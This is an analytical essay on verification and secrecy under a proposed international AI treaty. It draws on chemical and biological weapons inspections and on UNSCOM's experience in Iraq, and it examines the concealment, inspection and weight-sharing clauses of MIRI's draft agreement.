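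When Tucker's specialists met in 2002, the United States had repeatedly accused Iran of breaking the treaty but had never asked for an inspection. A government that requests an inspection has to give its reasons, and information given to the Council tends to leak, which could expose a spy or an intercepted phone line. The accused government might request a challenge inspection in return. A violator could also refuse entry, since refusing might do it less political damage than getting caught. Andersson Sundén and colleagues add that governments do not request challenge inspections of suspects protected by a great power.

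Governments have used other methods instead. The OPCW has sent special missions to Syria, Iraq, Ukraine and the United Kingdom, among other countries, to deal with the use or threatened use of poisons as weapons. The OPCW's *Circulation of Note Verbale No. 2026-0164524* (2026) records that France took part in a joint request for clarification in March 2026. Under this milder procedure, the other government must explain itself within ten days but does not have to let anyone in.

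Many members have also not made the arrangements that a rapid inspection would require. By the end of May 2025, 51 of the 193 had not named an airport or other point of entry for inspectors, and 20 had given no usable information about visas. In 2026 the Egyptian newspaper Shorouk also reported a warning from the OPCW's Director-General that she might have to suspend some monitoring in 2027 if members did not pay their contributions. The United States still owed most of its share of about 17 million euros.

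A 1998 US law also allows the president to refuse an inspection in the country if it may threaten national security, although the treaty contains no such exception. An American government with the same concern about AI inspections could pass a similar law, which would give the other side a good reason to do the same.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose an AI treaty under which monitors would watch computing continuously and an unusual pattern would automatically trigger an inspection, with no accusation needed. This would spare governments the political consequences of accusing one another, but it would require a steady flow of data from sites that the SL5 draft would cut off from the outside world. False alarms would also send inspectors into the data centres of innocent companies, so the number of inspections might depend more on how sensitive the alarm is than on how many companies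 cheated.

### The biological treaty that never got inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 came into force without inspectors, and governments tried from 1995 to 2001 to add them. Their draft protocol would have required declarations and allowed visits to declared sites and investigations of suspected ones. Its rules on secrecy closely followed the chemical treaty's, including a similar promise to be as unintrusive as possible. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001. Its negotiator, Donald Mahley, argued that the protocol would put national security and confidential business information at risk without making violators easier to catch.

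The American drug industry had opposed intrusive visits, and it had more to lose from them than chemical firms did. A drug company may make its product with a microbe that it has spent years improving. A thief could grow more of the microbe from a few living cells, so a stray sample could give away the firm's main asset. A sample of a finished chemical reveals what is in it, but not necessarily how to make it cheaply. Model weights are more like the microbe, because a thief with one copy can make more.

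Commercial secrecy was only one reason for the failure. Biological weapons are also harder to inspect for than chemical ones. A weapons maker does not need a large stockpile, because it can grow one from a small culture and sterilise its equipment afterwards. Many dangerous microbes also occur in nature, so finding anthrax near a laboratory proves less than finding sarin. Mahley's doubts about catching violators therefore had some basis, whatever the draft's effect on trade secrets.

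The United States had military secrets to protect as well. In September 2001 the *New York Times* revealed that American agencies had secretly built a small plant that could make germs and had tested a model of a Soviet germ bomb. Officials said the work was defensive, but inspectors might have found it hard to confirm this. Iran, China and several developing countries had a different objection. They wanted the protocol to loosen export controls on biological equipment, which Western governments refused to do.

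Unlike the biological protocol, the chemical treaty gave industry a commercial reason to support it. The treaty restricts trade in listed chemicals with countries that have not joined, so American chemical firms stood to lose export sales if the United States stayed out, and they lobbied the Senate to approve it. An AI treaty could create a similar incentive by allowing the sale of advanced chips only to companies in member states. This would work best on countries that import advanced chips and less well on the United States, whose companies design most of them.

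## Iraq, 1991 to 1998: secrecy for the regime's safety taken for hidden weapons

The rules for chemical plants mainly protect trade secrets, but in Iraq in the 1990s inspectors met secrecy meant to protect Saddam Hussein's life. After Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, the UN Security Council ordered it to give up its chemical and biological weapons, its nuclear weapons programme and its longer-range missiles. The Council created a team of inspectors, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), to check this alongside the IAEA, and made the lifting of trade sanctions depend on the result. Over the next seven years, inspectors and Iraqi guards often argued at the gates of sites. The worst confrontations began in 1996, after Iraq had destroyed or handed over almost all of its banned weapons.

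### Weapons destroyed without witnesses

In 1991 Iraq declared only part of its missile and chemical programmes and tried to hide its nuclear and biological ones. The Special Republican Guard, an elite force that also protected Saddam, hid missiles, uranium enrichment equipment and technical documents, according to the Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that investigated Iraq's weapons after the 2003 invasion.

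The inspections were more thorough than Saddam had expected. In July 1991 he told his son-in-law, Husayn Kamil, to destroy large numbers of undeclared weapons in secret. Iraq failed to document the destruction, so it could not prove that the weapons were gone. An inspector who knows that a missile once existed cannot easily tell whether it was destroyed or hidden. One of Saddam's advisers later said that the decision to destroy the weapons in secret had harmed Iraq about as much as the invasion of Kuwait.

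After Husayn Kamil fled to Jordan in August 1995, Iraq hurriedly admitted to more than it had declared. This embarrassed Rolf Ekeus, the Swedish diplomat who led UNSCOM. According to the declassified U.S. Department of Defense paper *Why did UNSCOM Executive Director Ekeus agree to the sensitive site modalities?*, his staff had essentially concluded that Iraq was complying on everything except biological weapons.

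UNSCOM had nearly missed the weapons, so it now reasonably began to investigate the organisation that had hidden them. But the investigation took inspectors to Special Republican Guard bases, and the Washington Institute, an American research organisation, traces the standoffs of March and June 1996 to these visits.

### Why Iraq blocked the gates

Captured Iraqi records and interviews with former inspectors support the explanation that Saddam obstructed UNSCOM in the late 1990s to shield his security services. After the 2003 invasion, the usual explanation was that he wanted his enemies, above all Iran, to suspect that he still had the weapons. He had good reason to worry about the security services' secrets, since Iraq broke up a CIA-backed coup plot in the summer of 1996. An inspector at a guard base could learn which units protected Saddam and how they communicated, which would also have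 been useful to a plotter.

Tariq Aziz, Iraq's deputy prime minister, complained that UNSCOM's facilities were serving as "a cover to detect" the security arrangements of Iraq's leaders, according to the Iraq Inquiry, the British public inquiry into the war. The leaders also had other motives. *Cheater's Dilemma*, an article in the journal *International Security*, is about how much to admit about past cheating when admitting it may bring more punishment. Iraq probably feared both punishment and spies.

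Iraq's public statements do not fit well with the theory that Saddam wanted to seem armed. In December 1997 Aziz told UNSCOM "for the public record" that the government had "not one gram of biological weapons". He also admitted that in 1991 it had decided to "deny and obliterate traces" of its biological programme, and said Iraq would volunteer no new information. His weapons claim turned out to be broadly true, but he had given the inspectors little reason to believe it.

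### Rules for sensitive sites

Ekeus and Aziz agreed on a compromise in June 1996. Iraq promised access to every site, and UNSCOM promised to respect Iraq's legitimate security concerns. If Iraq called a site sensitive, no more than four inspectors could enter, and they had to accept some delay. Ekeus thought he had no other way to make Iraq comply. He also argued that Iraq's promise of access to every site strengthened UNSCOM's rights.

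Less than a month later, Iraq blocked a team outside Baghdad, The Independent reported. When inspectors got in, they regularly found missing files, emptied rooms and wiped computers. Four people could not search a large base, and the delay gave the staff time to remove whatever they wanted to hide, whether it concerned weapons or Saddam's bodyguards.

Richard Butler, the Australian diplomat who succeeded Ekeus in 1997, told Aziz that December that the rules "had not worked". Aziz replied by dividing Iraq into five kinds of site, which Butler listed in the United Nations' *Letter Dated 17 December 1997 from the Executive Chairman* (1997):

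| Type of site | Access Iraq would allow |
|---|---|
| Factories, military camps and warehouses | Full access |
| Bases of the Republican Guard, intelligence and security services | Access under the 1996 rules, except to the most secret rooms |
| Presidential and "sovereign" sites, including ministry headquarters | No inspections or flights overhead |
| Private homes and other civilian sites | Access only if the owner agreed |
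| Embassies and foreign companies | UNSCOM had to ask the occupants |

The list fits the theory that Iraq was protecting its leaders, since the ordinary military sites were open and the palaces were closed. It doesn't prove this, because a government hiding weapons could have moved them to the palaces.

Butler asked for a list or map of the presidential sites so that the Security Council could see how much Iraq was excluding. Aziz said that a map would help the United States bomb them. He offered to provide one if the Council's president guaranteed in writing that this would never happen.

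Aziz did accept some changes for the security bases. Iraq would admit larger teams, in proportion to the size of the site, and reduce the delays. As soon as Iraq declared a site sensitive, the chief inspector and an Iraqi official could go in to make sure that nobody moved or burned anything. An AI treaty could use a similar rule, under which one inspector and one company officer would make sure that nobody deleted records before the two sides argued about who else could enter.

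### Diplomats in the palaces

Eight presidential complexes remained closed. Inter Press Service quoted Butler as saying they contained more than 1,000 buildings. The United States sent more than 25,000 troops to the Gulf during the dispute. Kofi Annan, the UN Secretary-General, flew to Baghdad and signed a memorandum with Aziz on 23 February 1998. The memorandum, which Annan sent to the Security Council in *Letter Dated 25 February 1998 from the Secretary-General* (1998), opened the eight sites to a "Special Group" of senior diplomats and weapons experts. The Council endorsed it and warned Iraq of the "severest consequences" if it broke its promise of access.

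UNSCOM and the IAEA kept most of the control over inspections. Under the procedures in Annan's *Letter Dated 9 March 1998 from the Secretary-General*, they decided whether and when to enter a site and chose the experts and the head of each team. At least two diplomats had to accompany each team as observers. Iraqi officials could object to a team entering a particular building, but the team only had to consider the objection.

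Twenty diplomats and more than 70 experts visited the sites between 26 March and 2 April. The visits went fairly smoothly, according to the group's report in Annan's *Letter Dated 15 April 1998 from the Secretary-General*. When nobody could find a key, Iraqi officials were often willing to break down the door, even a steel one. They objected more to satellite positioning equipment, aerial photographs, sketches of buildings and searches of computers, and they worried about who would see the results. Most of these objections concerned information useful for an air strike.

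The visits proved little about whether Iraq was hiding weapons, because the experts were surveying the sites rather than searching them, and Iraq had had over a month to prepare. Most buildings were almost empty, and Iraq said this was because it had expected an attack. The two sides settled disputes over equipment case by case, without agreeing on rules for later visits. Diplomats could see whether everyone behaved properly, but they could do little to stop an expert from later passing information to his own government.

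Iraq stopped inspections in August 1998 and the remaining monitoring at the end of October. UNSCOM withdrew its staff in December, just before the United States and Britain bombed Iraq for four days.

### Eavesdropping under UN cover

Three weeks after the bombing, two American newspapers reported that UNSCOM had helped the United States listen to Saddam's security services. In the *Washington Post*, Gellman (1999) described a joint operation in which inspectors' visits prompted Iraqi officials to move things and talk about it by radio. Lynch's *US Used UN to Spy on Iraq, Aides Say* (1999), in the *Boston Globe*, reported that American agents had listened in on the units responsible for Saddam's safety.

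Butler denied that his team had spied for anyone, and said he had never approved help that served one country's own purposes. Annan's spokesman said the Secretary-General had only rumours, not evidence. But American officials confirmed much of the story. They said they had installed the listening equipment at UNSCOM's request, that UN resolutions called on governments to provide such help, and that UNSCOM's leaders had received the parts of the intercepts relevant to weapons. The United States kept the rest. According to Arms Control Today's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament*, officials blamed Iraq for using the same institutions to guard both its weapons and its regime.

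In September 1996 Ekeus complained to the CIA's director that UNSCOM had taken part in three "special collection missions" that year but had not seen the data. A former American inspector, Scott Ritter, claimed that the CIA had worked closely with UNSCOM as early as 1992. Iraq knew some of this at the time. Its intelligence services reportedly intercepted the inspectors' phone calls and faxes, and by early 1998 it knew that UNSCOM also cooperated with Israel.

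Gellman (1999) reported a more serious abuse, which UNSCOM's leaders had not authorised. UNSCOM had cameras at more than 300 Iraqi sites, and in 1996 it began sending the pictures to Baghdad through radio relay stations. According to American officials and documents, the technicians who built the stations were intelligence operatives who hid antennas in them to intercept messages between Iraqi commanders and their troops, which had little to do with banned weapons.

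Ekeus doubted the report because Iraqi technicians had often taken the stations apart and should have noticed anything odd. The account depends on unnamed officials, so it is less certain than that of the joint operation. But the US government neither confirmed nor denied it. That January the government had categorically denied planting agents in UNSCOM teams, and it declined to repeat the denial.

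The camera relays are the closest precedent for the equipment a verifier might place in a data centre. If the report is right, Iraqi technicians handled the relays and still missed the antennas. A company could not rely on a quick examination of a foreign device, especially one that would stay for years in a room with model weights.

### How a locked gate became evidence

American analysts and many outsiders took Iraq's obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons. Before the 2003 invasion, the Wisconsin Project's *Iraq* described seven years of Iraqi tricks as "all aimed at protecting" the country's weapons programmes. According to a Washington Institute analysis from the time, inspectors in 1996 saw what were probably operational Scud missiles leaving a site Iraq had barred them from entering. Nobody found such missiles after the invasion.

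Charles Duelfer, UNSCOM's deputy head and later the leader of the Iraq Survey Group, reported in 2004 that Iraq had no chemical or biological weapons when the invasion began and was not rebuilding its nuclear programme, according to RFE/RL, an American-funded broadcaster. He thought some leftovers from before 1991 might exist. American troops recovered about 5,000 old chemical munitions over the following years, but these did not amount to a working arsenal.

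In a 2006 review of its own mistake, the CIA criticised its analysts for not looking at Iraq's behaviour through an "Iraqi prism", according to the National Security Archive (2012), a research group that obtained the review. In a passage quoted by PJ Media (2012), the review adds that analysts had spent too little time on the possibility that Iraq had changed and that its statements by the end of 1995 were mostly accurate.

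Analysts who expected deception could mistake even compliance for cheating. In a speech to the UN in February 2003, US Secretary of State Colin Powell cited an intercepted order to remove mentions of nerve agents. According to Arms Control Today's *Pentagon Details Hussein's Pre-Invasion Efforts*, a later Pentagon study found that Iraq had been trying to comply with the inspections.

How strongly a blocked inspection suggests hidden weapons depends on how often innocent states would also block one. Suppose, hypothetically, that inspectors think a state is equally likely to be hiding weapons or innocent, and that 80 percent of guilty states would block an inspection. If innocent states fear assassins and 70 percent of them would block it too, a blocked inspection raises the probability of guilt only from 50 to 53 percent. If only 5 percent of innocent states would block it, the probability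 rises to 94 percent.

A company with very high security turns away almost everyone, so a verifier learns little from being turned away. Managed access can make a refusal more revealing, because it gives an honest company a safe way to let inspectors in. But this works only if the company trusts the inspectors. The United States used UNSCOM to eavesdrop on Iraq, which gave Iraq a reason to refuse inspections even if it had no weapons to hide, and so made its refusals harder to interpret. A government that spies through inspectors therefore makes cheating harder for itself to detect and sharpens the tradeoff between transparency and security.

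### How far the case applies

Iraq's position was far worse than that of a state that chooses to join an AI treaty. It had lost a war, bore the burden of proof, and faced sanctions or bombing if it failed to meet it. The United States also wanted Saddam gone, and Congress made his removal official policy in 1998. When a reporter asked whether spying through UNSCOM would harm other agreements, State Department spokesman James Rubin called Iraq "a unique case in history" because other arms control arrangements are voluntary.

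Rubin was right about the law, but a voluntary treaty would not remove the temptation to spy. American officials told Gellman that they had considered the risk of discrediting arms control and had gone ahead because they judged the stakes high and discovery unlikely. Officials could make the same calculation about a rival's AI laboratory. UNSCOM also depended on governments for staff and intelligence, and a UN panel recommended in 1999 that inspectors be UN employees wherever possible. An inspection body's ability to resist being used for spying also depends on other features, including who sees its data.

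Iraq was also responsible for much of the suspicion. It had hidden real weapons programmes, and the Iraq Survey Group reported that Saddam had kept his scientists together and, according to many former officials, meant to resume work once sanctions ended. Analysts in 1996 were therefore right to doubt Iraq's statements, although they should have reconsidered when years passed without a major find. A company or government with no record of cheating would deserve more benefit of the doubt.

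The secret destruction of 1991 is easier to apply to AI, because something similar could happen without a war or a hostile inspector. To comply with a new treaty, a company might quietly delete a forbidden model and its logs. If a former employee later revealed that the model had existed, the company could not show that no copy survived. Declaring the model first and deleting it in front of a verifier would be safer.

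## A draft AI treaty's ban on concealment, applied to a high-security company

Governments have not negotiated an AI treaty with inspections, so the best text for testing where security becomes concealment is a private draft. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research organisation that expects superhuman AI built with present methods to cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains the draft's fifteen articles, each annotated. The concealment clause closely follows the one in the 1972 ABM Treaty, but the draft also provides for inspections, which the ABM Treaty did not.

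The November 2025 text is still current. Scher and colleagues presented their main argument at a conference in 2026 and referred readers to the earlier report for the articles. MIRI's *Summary* (2026), published in May, describes the same fifteen articles. The draft grew out of *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The book's authors wrote that they were not policymakers or well versed in international law. Scher and colleagues likewise present their version as an illustration and call many of its numbers guesses.

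### What the draft limits

The agreement is meant to stop anyone from building superintelligence, which it defines as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it, so the draft limits computation, banning training runs above 10^24 FLOP. By 2025, developers had trained about 30 models with more than ten times that amount, according to an estimate MIRI cites. Further training of an existing model may use up to 10^23 FLOP, and any run above 10^22 FLOP needs permission and monitoring.

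The United States and China would govern the agreement through an Executive Council that acts only when both agree. A Coalition Technical Body would receive declarations, track chips and coordinate inspections. Other countries could join, but the Council would start with these two members.

The limits fail if someone can secretly gather enough chips. The draft therefore covers every cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 AI chips. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI compares such a cluster to one at a well-funded university laboratory. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would need about a week to reach the monitoring threshold and two years to reach the banned level. A company with 10,000 chips would reach the banned level in 1.2 days, and one with 100,000 would reach it in under three hours.

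These are the duties that most affect a company's secrets:

| Subject | What the draft requires |
|---|---|
| Clusters above 16 H100s | Keep them only at declared sites, under monitoring |
| Register | Within 120 days of the agreement's start, list each cluster's location, chips, serial numbers and connections; update the list at least every 90 days |
| Moving chips | Give 14 days' notice and wait for the Technical Body's approval, except in emergencies |
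| Training above 10^22 FLOP | Report all code and data; obtain written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site |
| Suspected sites | Give inspectors access within 24 hours of the Council's call, at most 20 times a year in each country |

Companies could keep ownership of their chips, and large data centres could stay where they are. Owners of small clusters might have to move their chips into a bigger centre and use them remotely.

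The draft treaty's right to inspect suspected sites is modeled on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but it gives inspectors faster access. The convention lets a host delay entry for up to 108 hours. Under the draft, officials may also search people who leave the site while the inspectors wait, which chemical weapons inspectors may not do. But a challenge inspection needs the unanimous approval of the treaty's Council, so the United States and China could each veto an inspection of its own sites. Under the convention, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the OPCW's Council vote to stop it.

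Even after an inspection is vetoed, Article XII allows a member with credible evidence that another state is trying to build superintelligence to impose sanctions and, as a last resort, to sabotage or bomb the facilities. American analysts took Iraq's locked gates as evidence of hidden weapons, and a government could easily take a veto as evidence of a hidden superintelligence project.

### Purpose and effect

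Article X forbids "deliberate concealment measures which impede verification" by national technical means. The draft leaves out the sentence that protected current construction practices in 1972, and it has no equivalent of START's exemption for covers and shelters at missile bases. Its definition of national technical means is also unexpectedly broad, covering satellites, signals collection, and "cyber" capabilities that members use for verification.

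Read literally, that word would make ordinary computer security suspect. Each member promises not to interfere with the others' technical means, so an American company that removed a Chinese hacker from its network might put its government in breach. The isolated network that SL5 calls for would be a deliberate obstacle to cyber verification. Scher and colleagues probably did not intend this, since their notes on Article X mention satellite imagery, signals collection and other remote sensing, but not hacking. The draft also requires members to follow generally recognised principles of international law, but governments disagree about how far that law restricts hacking for intelligence in peacetime. That requirement would therefore not settle the question, and negotiators would have to delete the word or explain it.

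Under a test of purpose, a security measure breaks the clause only if the company means to keep a verifier from checking a treaty limit. Under a test of effect, the measure breaks the clause if the verifier can no longer check the limit, whatever the company's reasons. The clause combines the two tests, because "deliberate" concerns intention and "impede" concerns the result. Article V also refers to purpose when it forbids members to rotate small stocks of chips among sites "to defeat monitoring". For unauthorised training, the draft presumes that anyone who breaks the limits wants to build superintelligence, so motive need not be proved.

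The result of the effect test depends on which verification methods count. The clause refers only to national technical means, as did the 1972 clause it is modeled on, but MIRI's draft would also allow inspectors to work continuously at declared sites, with cameras and meters. If only remote observation counts, a wall that blocks a foreign antenna impedes verification even when an inspector is taking measurements behind it. It is more sensible to count every method in the agreement, as the five cases below do.

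### A shielded building without windows

Suppose a company declares a data centre with radio shielding, no windows and a conditioned power supply, as the SL5 draft recommends. The company wants to hide its work from foreign intelligence services, but Article X relies on those same services for much of the verification. The building fails the purpose test if any intention to hide from them counts, but passes if only an intention to hide a breach counts.

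The effect test gives a clearer answer. Shielding does not hide a large site's size, electrical substation or waste heat. Scher and colleagues expect satellites to recognise most sites with more than 10,000 H100 chips, which alone would draw about seven megawatts. Shielding does stop an outside antenna from picking up what the machines are doing, but inspectors could learn this from instruments inside the site.

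The power supply needs more care, because power measurements are one of the draft's methods for checking how a company uses its chips. Power conditioning smooths the pattern that a meter outside the building would record. Inspectors could put their meter on the machines' side of the conditioning equipment, but it would then record the pattern the company wants to keep from spies, so the readings would have to stay in the building.

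A company that kept out the meters as well as the antennas would fail the effect test. The verifier would not need to accuse it of concealment, because Article VII requires a company to switch off its chips if the Technical Body cannot get enough assurance about how it uses them.

### Staff whose names stay secret

Article IX is meant to help enforce a ban on research towards superintelligence. Its suggested methods include interviews by American and Chinese officials, auditors inside high-risk organisations, and monitoring the "employment status" of people who have worked on restricted subjects or work on related ones. It does not provide for tracking where researchers live or travel, but officials would need to know who these people are to interview them or notice when they change jobs.

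Scher and colleagues think monitoring is feasible because few people would need to be monitored. They estimate that leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, based partly on a count of names in public documents, such as the 470 contributors OpenAI listed for GPT-5. They could not count names for Anthropic or xAI, which had published too little.

A company may hide its engineers' names for a legitimate purpose, such as protecting them from foreign recruiters or from the kind of attacks that killed Iranian nuclear scientists. The concealment clause might not apply, since it covers only what national technical means could detect. But hiding the names from the Technical Body would defeat Article IX, so the measure fails the effect test unless the company hides them only from the public.

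Declaring engineers' names would be risky, because the Technical Body has to pass on what it receives to the United States and China. A Chinese intelligence officer could learn which American engineers had worked on the most sensitive methods. A company could reduce this risk by listing each engineer by number and job description, and revealing a name only when officials chose that number for an interview. However, this would not help officials follow careers, because to do that they would have to recognise an engineer who had left for a secret project.

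The draft also protects people who report breaches by voiding any non-disclosure agreement that would stop them and requiring members to offer them asylum. An employee could therefore come forward even if the verifier had never heard of her. A foreign intelligence service could also use these rules as a respectable pretext for approaching someone with access to the weights, although they protect only people who report in good faith.

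### Chips moved at short notice

A company that discovers a break-in or expects an attack might want to move its chips overnight. The draft normally requires 14 days' notice, and inspectors may watch the move. In an emergency, a company may move chips for safety or security reasons without advance notice, as long as the Technical Body and the Council are notified as soon as practicable. The Technical Body then checks that the move happened as reported.

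The purpose test is more useful here than for the building, because the exception depends on the reason for the move and there may be evidence of that reason, such as records of the break-in. The effect depends on how long the chips are out of sight. A few hours in a lorry would do no harm, but 1,000 H100s could complete a banned training run in less than 12 days, so a company that reported a move two weeks late could already have used the chips for one. Inspectors could use serial numbers to confirm that the same chips had arrived, but not to find out what the chips had computed.

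The draft sets no limit on the number of emergency moves. Under START, a side that had dispersed its missiles in a crisis could afterwards face two extra requests to display them. An AI treaty could similarly require an immediate inspection after every emergency move, which would discourage false claims of emergency.

The ordinary 14-day notice creates a risk for honest companies. The United States and China would both know when a shipment of chips was due to leave, which would give their spies time to plan a theft or tamper with the equipment. A company could wipe the machines before the journey and hide the schedule from the public, but the government it feared most would still know when they were leaving.

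### No entry for foreign nationals

A company that turned away foreigners to meet RAND's highest security level for training methods would nearly always pass a purpose test, because foreign spies are a real danger. A company that was breaking the treaty would also nearly always pass if it gave the same reason.

The ban's effect depends on how the company uses its chips. If it wants to train a model with more than 10^22 FLOP, Chinese and American inspectors must both approve the run in writing at the site, after checking that the code uses only techniques on an approved list. An American company that refused to admit the Chinese inspector could not start the run. The draft has no national security exception to this requirement.

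A company that only ran existing models might have more freedom. Article VII(5) allows the Technical Body to use different methods at sites that are sensitive for national security, with more automated checks and less access for foreign inspectors. Scher and colleagues had in mind armed forces and intelligence agencies, whose data centres may have nothing to do with AI. They add in their notes that centres previously used to train the most advanced models might need more monitoring. A leading AI company's main data centre would be sensitive but also well suited to breaking the rules, so the company could not count on lighter checks.

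A government can also keep foreigners out by repeatedly rejecting proposed members of a challenge inspection team. The inspected country must approve the team's members, and the draft has no rule against this. The IAEA's rules at least let its Director General take such a case to the Board of Governors.

### An address known only to the treaty's members

The draft requires a company to declare where its clusters are, but does not require anyone to publish the list. A company could therefore keep an address from the public and pass both tests, as long as it had declared the address. If it also hid the address from the Technical Body, it would break Article V and fail the effect test.

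Secrecy from the public makes verification slightly harder. Scher and colleagues want to combine satellites with open sources and tips from insiders. A journalist who found an unmarked data centre could not tell whether its owner had declared it, but she could report it to the Technical Body, which could look it up.

Keeping the register secret would protect the company less than it seems, because Washington and Beijing would both receive it and might use it to guide an attack. Scher and colleagues want chips kept in a limited number of places, partly because this would make the chips easier to disable if a member broke the agreement. The MIRI draft does not specify how precise locations must be, but even coordinates as coarse as START's would do little to protect a large building above ground.

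Negotiators could make the concealment clause easier to obey by dropping the word "deliberate", as START did, and judging a measure by whether it impedes any of the agreement's verification methods, not only remote observation. They could also exempt security measures at declared sites where inspectors can do their work. An honest company would then not have to prove its motives, and hiding a cluster would still be a breach.

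### Whether a rival would receive the weights

Article X requires the Technical Body to protect commercial and state secrets, and inspectors at suspected sites may tell the Council only what is relevant to the agreement. But the article also requires the Technical Body to give the United States and China all the information it receives or generates, and it may not "filter or withhold" any of it. Both governments would therefore receive any secret the Technical Body learns.

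This matters for model weights because Article IV requires the company's government to give the Technical Body checkpoints, including the finished model, on request during a monitored training run. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved at some point in training. Taken literally, the two articles would send an American company's weights to Beijing and a Chinese company's weights to Washington.

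Article XIII has the opposite effect. It allows the Technical Body to test new models, and provides that members "will not gain access to AI models they did not train" unless the owner agrees. A lawyer would probably treat this as an exception to the general duty to share information, but the draft does not settle which rule prevails. The Technical Body might instead examine the weights without taking them away. Article IV bars inspectors from removing data or storage devices from a training site. It expressly allows them to review code and data there, but does not expressly allow them to review checkpoints. It leaves the details of monitoring to an annex that does not yet exist.

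Scher and colleagues do not resolve the conflict in their notes. They explain how the draft protects training data, which may contain medical records or trade secrets, but do not discuss the risk to checkpoints. A footnote on chip monitoring recommends giving the verifying body only the information it needs. They explain the duty to share everything by saying that Washington and Beijing would insist on verification based on their own analysis. An appendix describes an earlier stage in which the two governments would exchange yearly confidential reports on their most important AI systems, without weights or algorithms. This exclusion suggests that Scher and colleagues recognised how sensitive weights are, but Article X does not include it.

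A rival's gain from stealing weights would depend on the model. New models would have to be trained with less than 10^24 FLOP. DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, whose weights anyone can download, each took several times as much. Better training methods would make a new model stronger than an old one trained with the same compute, but a government with its own advanced models might still gain little from a copy.

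Companies could continue training their best models from before the agreement with runs of up to 10^23 FLOP, but every run above 10^22 FLOP would need monitoring. A checkpoint from such a run would contain all the weights of the old model, slightly changed. A large company would reach the monitoring threshold quickly, since 10,000 H100s would pass it in about 17 minutes. A company that wanted to keep its best model away from the Technical Body could make only very small updates to it.

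Training methods would be exposed too, because American and Chinese inspectors would both read the code of every monitored run. The approved list of techniques would limit the damage, since a run could use only methods the Technical Body already knew about. But a company would presumably have to disclose a valuable unpublished method to get it onto the list.

A short amendment could protect the weights by stating that checkpoints stay at the company's site, that the Technical Body tests them there, and that its duty to share information does not cover them. Protecting the methods would be harder, because the draft's ban on new training techniques cannot be enforced without inspecting code.

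### Why the draft asks for so much

Scher and colleagues admit that their plan "risks leaking sensitive information due to verification" and gives up the American lead in AI. They accept these drawbacks because they think racing towards superintelligence is worse. They argue that nobody knows how to make a superintelligence safe and that even a 10 percent chance of extinction would justify stopping, possibly for decades. By their reasoning, one secret project anywhere could be fatal, so the verifier has to be able to find it.

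This explains why the draft covers chips that companies already own. Some other proposals would track only new chips, on the grounds that these will soon outnumber the old ones. Scher and colleagues reply that the danger depends on how many chips are untracked, not on their share of the total. They also think voluntary registration would reassure nobody, because each of the two powers would assume the other was hiding chips.

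The 16-chip threshold is a compromise. According to the notes, clusters of 100,000 chips are easy to find and clusters of 10,000 probably are too, but it is unclear whether verifiers could find clusters of 1,000, and finding clusters of fewer than 100 may be quite difficult. The draft restricts research partly to keep this threshold workable. If better methods cut the necessary computation to about a third each year, the Technical Body would have to lower the threshold from 16 chips to about five after one year and to fewer than two after two years.

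Inspectors need to be on site because the built-in controls on present chips are too easy to defeat. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that chips with secure controls would take two to five years to develop. If that work succeeds, the most intrusive inspections might be temporary. A company would still face them in the first years, when the inspectors would be new and their procedures untested.

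The demands follow from the drafters' view of the danger, and a government that didn't share that view would have little reason to accept them. If it thought extinction very unlikely and saw superintelligence mainly as a source of military power, it would be giving up secrets and a possible advantage for very little in return.

### Whether any state would sign

Scher and colleagues concede that neither the United States nor China was worried enough in 2025 to agree to a halt. MIRI replies that political will can appear suddenly, for example after a near miss or a surge of public pressure. It also proposes starting with smaller steps, in which the two governments would promise not to use AI for certain purposes, such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and begin tracking chips at home. Later they would set up secure lines between officials and notify each other of major training runs.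 They would negotiate limits and test ways to verify them only after these steps.

In 2026 the United States and China agreed on an AI incident line, which resembles one of these middle steps. By November they had not agreed to notify each other of training runs.

Fear of extinction could make the bargain over access that Coe and Vaynman describe easier or harder to reach. If both governments feared superintelligence, each would want more certainty that the other was not building it. Each would also have less to lose from inspections, because neither would want to use its lead to build superintelligence. But if only one was afraid, the other could sign the treaty and keep a secret project, hoping to win the race while its rival complied.

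The terms for leaving would put off many governments. A country would have to give 12 months' notice and, during that time, hand over or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. Under New START, a party could leave on three months' notice and keep its missiles. Scher and colleagues acknowledge they found no clear precedent for going this far.

Countries outside the Council would get worse terms than its two founders. A British company's declarations would go to Washington and Beijing, but the British government would see American and Chinese declarations only if the Council chose to share them. In return, Britain could buy AI chips and use them under supervision, which the draft would normally deny to countries that stayed out of the treaty. Scher and colleagues also mention sanctions for reluctant states. The Council could admit Britain and give it the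 same information as the founders, but each new member would gain a veto over challenge inspections.

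## Checking a training run without seeing the weights

Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, inspectors could demand a copy of a model's weights while a company was still training it. They could learn most of what they need without a copy, since their main questions are how the company made the model and how much computation it used. A computer in a sealed room could examine the weights and report only whether the company's account was true. Researchers have designed several such systems and tested some of the parts, but nobody has yet built a complete one that two rival governments could rely on.

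### What a verifier and a thief each need

A verifier can often confirm something about a model's weights without obtaining them, whereas a thief has to obtain them. The same is not true of an address, because a verifier who can check an address also has it.

| Item | What a verifier needs | What a thief or spy wants | Do the needs overlap? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence and place of the site | The address, to compare with the declaration and send inspectors | The address, to bribe staff, break in or plan sabotage | Yes |
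| Chip count | Number and type, to work out how much the site could compute | The same figures, to judge a rival's capacity | Yes, though they don't help anyone steal a model |
| Power use | Totals, to compare with the declared work | Rapid readings, which can reveal what the chips are doing | Only if the readings are detailed |
| Network traffic | Proof that it belongs to declared work | The contents | Not if the verifier receives only hashes |
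| Code | Proof that the declared program ran and used permitted methods | The text | Yes, if a person has to read it |
| Training data | Proof that the run used the declared data | The data | Not if a machine does the check |
| Architecture (the model's design) | The model's size | The whole design | In part |
| Weights | Proof that they came from the declared run | The numbers themselves | No |

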